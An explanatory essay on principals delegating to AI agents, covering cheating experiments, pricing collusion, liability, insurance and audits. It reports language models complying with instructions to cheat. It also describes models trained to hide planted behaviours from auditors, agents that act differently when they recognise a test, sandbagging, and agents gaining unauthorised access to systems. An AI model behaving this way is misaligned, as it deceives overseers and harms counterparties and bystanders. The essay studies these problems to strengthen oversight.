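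About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, about 75% were honest with rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the dial. The two studies gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the drop in honesty to vague instructions, which let people profit from dishonesty without spelling it out and so make it feel less wrong. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and somebody who left it in the middle may not have considered that lying. But the results held when the researchers renamed the ends of the dial, and this problem does not affect the fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules.

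These results suggest that *w* is not a fixed trait. A factory manager who would refuse to write "have the waste tipped into the river" may be willing to write "minimise disposal costs". The manager would then behave like a principal with a low *w*, and may prefer not to know how the agent keeps costs down. Used-car buyers want to find out about hidden faults because they pay for them, but a principal who profits from an agent's conduct can have a reason to avoid learning about it.

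Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by their writers' own description, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. The agents' responses differed much more. Many of the 975 people paid to act as human agents refused to cheat, even though they had a financial incentive to follow their instructions. When four language models were given the instructions that asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

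Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. For each dollar hidden, the principal kept 35 cents that would otherwise have gone to the charity, which had no say. On average, principals intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant gap. The models followed about 60% of instructions to cheat fully, a smaller share than in the dice task. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks.

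Human delegates therefore give bystanders some protection, because some refuse to do harm whatever the principal wants. Those models mostly lacked this reluctance. Köbis and colleagues tried adding three kinds of warning, from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best, particularly at the end of the principal's own message. But a principal who wants the agent to cheat will not add it, and a company that supplies agents for many tasks cannot write a ban for each one. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often, though GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to discourage from cheating.

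A supplementary experiment comes closest to the example with two visible types of agent. Principals chose an agent after seeing a series of its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. Full information about the agents' honesty therefore increased demand for dishonest ones.

This pattern existed before language models. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) describes an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber in which principals chose people to divide money with others on their behalf. The principals tended to pick those who gave away the least, and donations fell. In the paper's own experiment, by contrast, people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more generously.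 Members of a group contributed to a common target, and all risked losing their money if the group missed it. A selfish agent therefore harms its own principal as well as the others, which gives the principal a reason to choose a better one.

### Agents that set prices

Firms already use software to set prices, and the resulting harm falls on consumers. A shopper is a party to the sale and can refuse to buy, but has no say in the shop's choice of pricing software and can't avoid a high price if every nearby shop charges it. Frank's honest people protect themselves by finding other honest partners, but a shopper can't do that if the other shops all use similar agents.

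Hadfield and Koh review evidence that independent pricing agents can keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found this in 2020 in simulated markets with programs that learn by trial and error, and Sara Fish and colleagues found it in 2024 with language models. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software and found that profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software had only made stations better at judging demand.

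Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that such programs collude because they stop experimenting too soon. Suppose a program cuts its price a few times early in training, happens to earn little, and stops considering price cuts. If its rival does the same, both keep prices high, because neither retries the cuts that would win customers. The owners may know only that profits have risen, so neither has a reason to replace its agent.

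In a hypothetical market, two shops together sell 100 items a day at $10, and each item costs them $8. Their agents learn to charge $11, and 10 customers stop buying. The shops' joint daily profit rises from $200 to $270. The 90 customers who still buy lose $90, and those who stop lose about $5 between them, so consumers lose about $95 while the shops gain $70. In the waste example, a principal with *w* above 0.2 chose the harmless agent. Here the shops' joint gain outweighs their concern for customers unless *w* is above about 0.74. A principal who cares enough about outsiders to keep waste out of the river may therefore still accept the higher prices.

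A supplier of pricing agents has no reason to hide from buyers that the agents tend to raise prices. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a seller could bring about collusion indirectly by supplying competing firms with agents that keep prices high. Köbis and colleagues quote marketing to landlords in which a rent-setting program was described as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", a quality that tenants would have feared. They say the program engaged in unlawful price fixing, but their source is the US Justice Department's August 2024 announcement that it was suing the program's maker, RealPage, so this was an accusation.

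Some effects of AI agents on prices may benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh expect agents that shop for people to compare prices and make searching easier, and they cite models in which such agents push prices down. The studies of pricing agents don't show how prices would settle if both buyers and sellers used agents.

### Making the principal pay

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, can make a self-interested principal behave as if it cared about them. If the factory expects to pay for a share *s* of the residents' loss, the harmful agent earns it 11 − 5*s*, which is less than 10 once *s* exceeds one fifth. The factory then chooses the harmless agent, even if the residents know nothing about the agent's type. A factory that already has some concern for the residents needs less liability. If it gives their uncompensated loss a weight of 0.1, it will choose the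 harmless agent once it expects to pay for more than a ninth of the harm.

The factory's choice depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for, which can be much smaller than the share a court would award. If residents can trace the waste to the factory and win full compensation 15% of the time, the expected payment is 0.75, and the harmful agent is still the better choice for the factory. At 25%, the expected payment is 1.25, and the factory switches. If courts award three times the harm, a 7% chance of paying is enough to make it switch.

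A principal also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the harmful agent usually does no damage but has a 1 in 100 chance each month of causing a disaster that costs 500. The average harm is still 5 a month, but a factory with assets of 80 can expect to pay at most 0.8, less than the 1 it gains, even if it would lose every lawsuit. Liability gives a factory enough reason to avoid the risk only if its assets exceed 100. It therefore deters rare disasters less well than frequent small harms, particularly among small firms, and AI agents may let small firms operate on a scale that once required a large one.

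The dial experiment suggests another weakness. If a principal is liable only for harm it asked for, it has a reason to give its agent a goal and leave the method open. Strict liability, which requires the principal to pay for harm its agent causes even if nobody was at fault, removes this incentive. But it also discourages some careful, useful uses of agents, because firms would have to pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

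The software company could be liable instead. It would then raise the price of the harmful agent by the amount it expected to pay, which has the same effect on the factory's choice. But this works only if the company can tell in advance which agents will do harm. If the harm comes from instructions that the factory wrote, the company can't tell either, and has to charge every customer the same price.

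Another problem with liability for high prices is that the agents may not have broken any law. American competition law mainly punishes agreements between competitors, and two programs that learned separately to keep prices high may never have made one. The threshold is also higher, since the expected payment in the shop example would have to exceed about 74% of the harm. Private plaintiffs in American price-fixing cases can claim triple damages, which would lower the necessary chance of paying to about a quarter, but they would first have to prove an agreement.

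### Insurers and hidden types

Firms that face large and uncertain payments will want insurance. This brings back ordinary adverse selection, because the insurer bears the cost of the harm and sets the price but usually knows less about the agent than the firm using it.

Suppose firms are liable for all the harm their agents do. A harmless agent still causes accidents that cost 1 a month on average, while a harmful agent costs 6. To avoid the uncertainty, a firm will pay up to 1.5 more than its expected liability for full insurance, so firms with harmless agents will pay up to 2.5 and firms with harmful agents up to 7.5. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and each makes up half the market, it must charge 3.5 to break even. Firms with harmless agents then stop buying cover, and the premium rises to 6, which the remaining firms still pay. Firms with harmless agents keep buying cover only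 if harmful agents make up no more than 30% of the market.

Insurance also weakens the incentive that liability created. A firm with full cover that switches to a harmful agent earns 1 more and pays no extra premium, because the insurer doesn't notice the change. The insurer can prevent this by making firms pay part of every claim. The switch causes 5 in extra harm, so a firm that pays for more than a fifth of it has a reason to keep the harmless agent. Offering partial cover at a lower premium would also help to sort firms by type, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's screening model.

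A law could require every firm that uses AI agents to buy insurance. Firms with harmless agents could then no longer leave the insurance market, but they would pay 3.5 to cover a risk that costs 1, while the other firms would pay the same to cover one that costs 6. Firms with harmless agents might respond by not using agents, so the unraveling could move from the insurance market to the market for agents. The requirement would at least ensure there was money to compensate victims of a rare disaster.

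Insurers normally learn how risky a customer is from past claims and adjust premiums to match. But a firm can change its agent's instructions at any time, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk. Claims may also arrive together. Fires at different factories are usually separate events, but if a thousand factories run the same model, one flaw can harm the neighbours of every factory at once.

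Some insurers have responded by narrowing their cover. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies from January 2026. Such exclusions need not be a sign of adverse selection, since an insurer with no record of claims may exclude a risk because it cannot price it, even if its customers know no more than it does.

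In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before covering it, but such an assessment measures ability, and an agent that harms outsiders may still perform exactly as its owner expects. To price the harm that a factory's agent does to people downstream, an insurer would have to test how the agent treats outsiders when the factory gains from mistreating them. Mandatory audits might supply that evidence.

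## Auditing what an agent is disposed to do

Insurers, hauliers and courts can respond to an agent's disposition only if somebody can establish what it is. According to the full-disclosure result, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed in 1981, the owners of good agents may supply the evidence voluntarily.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose an auditor scores agents on how fairly they treat counterparties, and scores of 0, 50 and 100 are equally common. Each owner knows its agent's score and can publish or withhold it, but cannot publish a false one. Hauliers offer each owner terms whose value to the owner equals the score they expect the agent to have.

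If no owner publishes a score, hauliers expect a score of 50, so the owner of an agent that scored 100 does better by publishing. The remaining unpublished scores are then 0 or 50, so hauliers expect 25, and the owner of an agent that scored 50 also does better by publishing. Only the agents that scored 0 are left without a published score, and hauliers treat a missing score as a 0.

The owner of a fair-dealing agent acts first, as the owners of the best cars do in Akerlof's market, but those car owners withdraw, while the agent's owner keeps trading at the agent's full value.

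If an audit costs the owner 30, the owner of a 100 still pays for one, because the remaining 70 is more than the 50 they would get by staying silent. The owner of a 50 would have only 20 left after paying, less than the 25 that hauliers now offer for silent agents, so only the owner of a 100 publishes an audit. This outcome depends on what hauliers initially believe about silent agents. If they already valued them at 0, the owner of a 50 would pay for an audit to get the remaining 20, and that outcome would also be stable. When an audit costs less than 25, the owner of a 50 publishes in either case.

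### Why owners keep quiet anyway

The hauliers in this example draw the right conclusion from silence, which real people often fail to do. In the laboratory game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

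If hauliers valued an agent with no published audit at 60, the owner of an agent worth 50 would lose by publishing its audit. A haulier who deals with hundreds of agents may learn from experience to value unpublished ones less, but one who hires a new kind of agent once a year probably will not. A VoxEU article about voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what non-disclosure means.

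An owner may also be silent because the agent has never been audited. Suppose half of all agents, good and bad alike, have never had an audit, and hauliers cannot tell which owners are hiding a score. Owners of audited agents that scored 100 or 50 publish. The silent group then consists of the unaudited agents, which average 50, and a smaller number of audited agents that scored 0. This group averages 37.5, so the owner of an agent that scored 0 gets 37.5 by staying silent. Most AI agents are new and few have had an independent audit, so a buyer today has good reason to infer very little from silence.

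Even a perfect audit score brings no benefit unless the people who see it reward it. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment often ignored systems whose quality they could verify, and people outside a deal cannot reward anyone for not harming them. Hauliers would like an agent that scores high for fair dealing, but a factory choosing an agent to negotiate with them might prefer one that scores low.

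### Searching for a disposition that somebody planted

The reasoning so far assumes that an auditor can score a disposition accurately. In some ways an AI agent is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can put a copy of an agent through 300 practice negotiations, which a haulier cannot do with a purchasing manager. If the agent cheats in 1% of deals, 300 simulated deals have a 95% chance of including at least one in which it cheats. The results apply to every other copy that runs the same model with the same instructions. An auditor with access to the model can also record the activity inside its network while it works, and alter that activity to see what changes.

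Researchers have tested these advantages on models with a secret known to the experimenters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in training by illegitimate means and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. One model is too few to give a success rate, and teams that know the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

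Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 such models and used a language-model agent as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were easy to see, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain situations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models, by a weaker or a stronger method, to stop admitting the behaviour when questioned.

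The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged the guesses, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the most useful tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many different opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual question-and-answer format.

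Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The same tool found the behaviour 86.6% of the time in models that had learned it from documents and received the weaker concealment training. In models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models an agent would resemble if it acquired a bad disposition naturally.

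Access to the models' internals gave limited help. On models that learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, the five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger concealment training, the tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Part of the problem was the investigator, which often ignored useful tools or chased false leads. One tool, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, often led models to confess to faults they did not have.

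One of the planted behaviours resembles selective cheating. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. The investigator succeeded by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users tended to say they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An agent that paid large hauliers on time and cheated small ones might be just as hard to catch by asking ordinary questions. A haulier exchanging messages with the agent couldn't use the technique that worked here, because it requires access that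 only the agent's owner or developer can give.

Real audits could go better than these because a haulier wants to know only about cheating, which is an easier question than whether a model has any odd behaviour, and because stronger investigators should outperform Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They could also go worse. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops in the ordinary way. Ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor who made ten accusations against every agent would find many faults but could not clear any agent.

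### How much an audit has to catch

Frank's payoffs show how success rates like these could affect honest agents. Suppose an audit never fails an honest agent and catches a share *d* of the dishonest ones, and agents then deal only with others that got the same result. Let *S* be the share of honest agents among those that pass. An honest agent earns 4*S* on average. A dishonest one earns 2 + 4*S* if it passes and 2 if it fails, so its average is 2 + 4*S*(1 − *d*). Honest agents earn more than dishonest ones only if *S* × *d* is greater than one half.

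Since *S* can't be more than 1, the audit has to catch more than half of the cheats to help. If it catches 35.5% of them, cheats would earn more than honest agents whatever the mix. If it catches 58.0%, honest agents would earn more if they made up more than about 72% of the population, and at 86.6% they would need to make up only about 15%. An audit of middling accuracy could therefore help honest agents only in a market where most agents are already honest.

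An audit that wrongly fails some honest agents has to catch a much larger share of cheats. If it fails one honest agent in ten, as in the earlier example of copied signals, it has to catch more than 80% of cheats. Measuring how often an audit fails honest agents therefore matters almost as much as measuring how often it catches cheats.

These percentages are based on success rates from a search for planted quirks, so they illustrate the scale of the problem but don't predict the results of an audit of purchasing agents. They also leave out other protections, such as deposits.

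### Agents that behave differently in a test

An agent can pass thousands of trials and still behave differently in real deals if it can tell the two apart. It might notice that the haulier's company has no website, that no money changes hands, or that the same offer has arrived a hundred times. It may have learned different habits for trials and real deals without any plan to deceive.

Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of real deals but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in them. The auditor needs about 3,000 simulated deals for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat, instead of the 300 needed if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. In related work, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which outside questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform in tests.

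Auditors can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by basing the test on records of real negotiations or by posing as ordinary customers. They can also examine finished deals, such as whether a factory paid its invoices last year. That fact does not depend on what the factory's agent thought was happening, but it may be a poor guide to the agent's behavior if its instructions changed last week.

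### Checking that the audited agent is the one in the deal

An audit covers one combination of model, instructions and tools. The owner can later rewrite the instructions or, with only moderate effort, retrain the model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in a model with a single training pass through 6,000 example conversations, half of which showed the behaviour being planted. A company could do the same the day after its model passed an audit.

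Owners can also replace the model altogether. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied services that resell access to well-known models, often in places where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. In those tests, 11 of the 24 model connections they checked failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

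The resellers' scores for harmful answers also differed from the official service's. They were sometimes lower and sometimes nearly twice as high, so an audit of the official model would have misled the resellers' customers about disposition as well as ability. Zhang and colleagues caution that their identity test gives probabilities and does not prove which model was running or that a reseller meant to deceive, and that a reseller that passes once may switch models later. Since 15 of the 17 services came from individuals whose identity customers could not verify, a customer who discovered a swap would have had little recourse.

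Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that models can identify their family and developer but rarely their size, and that they often claim another identity when instructed to. It reports that trained classifiers distinguished compressed models from the originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The provider can also detect well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

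A cheaper and more accurate method relies on each model's tendency to favour certain numbers when asked to pick one at random from a list. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran five such prompts 50 times each and compared the pattern of answers with 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted source. For the four models they studied in detail, the checks were right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents each.

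The 99.5% is an average over 16 cases per model, 15 of them substitutions and only one honest service, so even a test that wrongly flagged an honest provider 5% of the time could reach it. Miao and colleagues set their threshold at 5%. At that rate, a customer who ran the check every day could expect about 18 false alarms a year from an honest provider.

The test also reacts to changes other than substitution. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but told it to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. A purchasing agent has pages of instructions, so a comparison with the bare model would flag nearly every honest factory. A haulier would need a reference copy with the same instructions, and even then would learn only that something had changed, which might be harmless, such as the tone of the agent's greetings. A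 dishonest provider could also recognise the five prompts and answer them with the genuine model.

Attestation has the agent's computer prove what it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. When software loads into one, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the operator doesn't control. An auditor could publish the fingerprint of the model and instructions it had tested, and a haulier's software could refuse to deal with an agent whose fingerprint differed. Identical fingerprints would also let agents recognise exact copies of themselves, which the simplest program equilibrium requires. But providers have to adopt the hardware before anyone benefits. Cryptographic proofs could do a similar job without special chips,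 but they need much more computation for large models.

A factory would not want its price limit in a fingerprinted text that an auditor reads, and it has to change prices often anyway. It could leave the limit out of the fingerprint, but it could then hide an instruction to dispute invoices in the part left out. One answer is to let that part contain only a number. Attestation would then guarantee that the haulier was dealing with the agent that passed the audit, and the weak point would be the audit's accuracy.

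### What developers and identity standards reveal

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected the public information about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries about safety. Only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Much of the information was also missing about how agents identify themselves and behave on other people's websites, which matters most to counterparties. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

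If buyers treated a blank entry as the worst possible score, developers would have a strong reason to fill it in. The blanks suggest that developers don't expect this reaction, much like the players who withheld information in Jin and colleagues' game. Some entries are probably blank because nobody ran a test. The Index can't distinguish these from withheld results, since Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents.

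The Index also reports that nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Auditing a few models would therefore reveal something about most agents, although each company's instructions and tools would need separate examination.

Most of the agents do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI, so a haulier may not know that there is an agent to ask about. Standards for identity and payment address part of this problem. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, buyers digitally sign a record of what they have authorised an agent to buy. A haulier can use such a record to check that the factory authorised its agent to sign a contract, and to hold the factory to the contract. The ERC-8004 registry, described earlier, covers identities and ratings.

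The haulier can't tell from an agent's identity or authorisation whether it will deal fairly. A dishonest factory can authorise a dishonest agent with a valid signature. Identity helps indirectly, because a bad payment record or a court judgment has to attach to somebody. It helps most when it leads back to a registered company, which is harder to replace than an account name. It also gives bystanders someone to sue if they discover which agent harmed them.

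### Audit laws and voluntary promises

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws regulating AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither requires companies to have an audit. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone not registered with the state from selling certain AI audits. Auditors must not check their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates an optional, higher status for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks.

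AB 1405 covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit might find that a company has good procedures without anyone testing what its agent does. Whether the audit protects outsiders depends on the law in question. California has laws on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots, among others, so an audit may well concern harm to bystanders. But unless a state law requires controls on how a purchasing agent treats its suppliers, an audit of the agent's honesty towards hauliers falls outside the scheme, and anyone can sell one.

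SB 813 also gives companies a reason to pay for an audit when customers don't care about the result. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. This could encourage companies to avoid harming bystanders, who can sue even though they can't refuse a deal. Mondaq advises investors to ask questions when a company has no audit record. Investors who did so would be suspicious of missing information, as the full-disclosure result requires, although they would mostly be worried about lawsuits.

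On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster. The criteria for the higher status are due by 1 May 2027. The main work on the register is due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator, and oversight by the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both claim to have passed, and a customer would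 have no way to compare them.

The accord covers some harm to bystanders. It asks companies to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and to monitor capabilities related to biological and chemical threats. None of the areas it names concerns honesty in bargaining, so a model that promised prompt payment and then disputed every invoice would not breach it. According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

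California may go further. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from four experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They also want companies to prove they can shut a model down, and the state to have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Legislators could not introduce bills based on these proposals before 7 December.

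Mandatory audits would solve the problem of owners who keep quiet, but the ones proposed in California would look only for very large harms. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. A few factories dumping waste into a river would fall far below that threshold. The panel's members argue that a system of accredited auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, a more direct way to make a company answer for harm to outsiders.

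Auditors have hidden types too, since some are stricter than others and customers can't easily tell which. If the companies they examine choose and pay them, lenient auditors may win more work, and a passing score will gradually become weaker evidence of how an agent is disposed to act. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel suggested that the state license auditors, withdraw the licenses of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. An auditor has less to lose by failing a company's agent if it doesn't depend on that company for its next contract.
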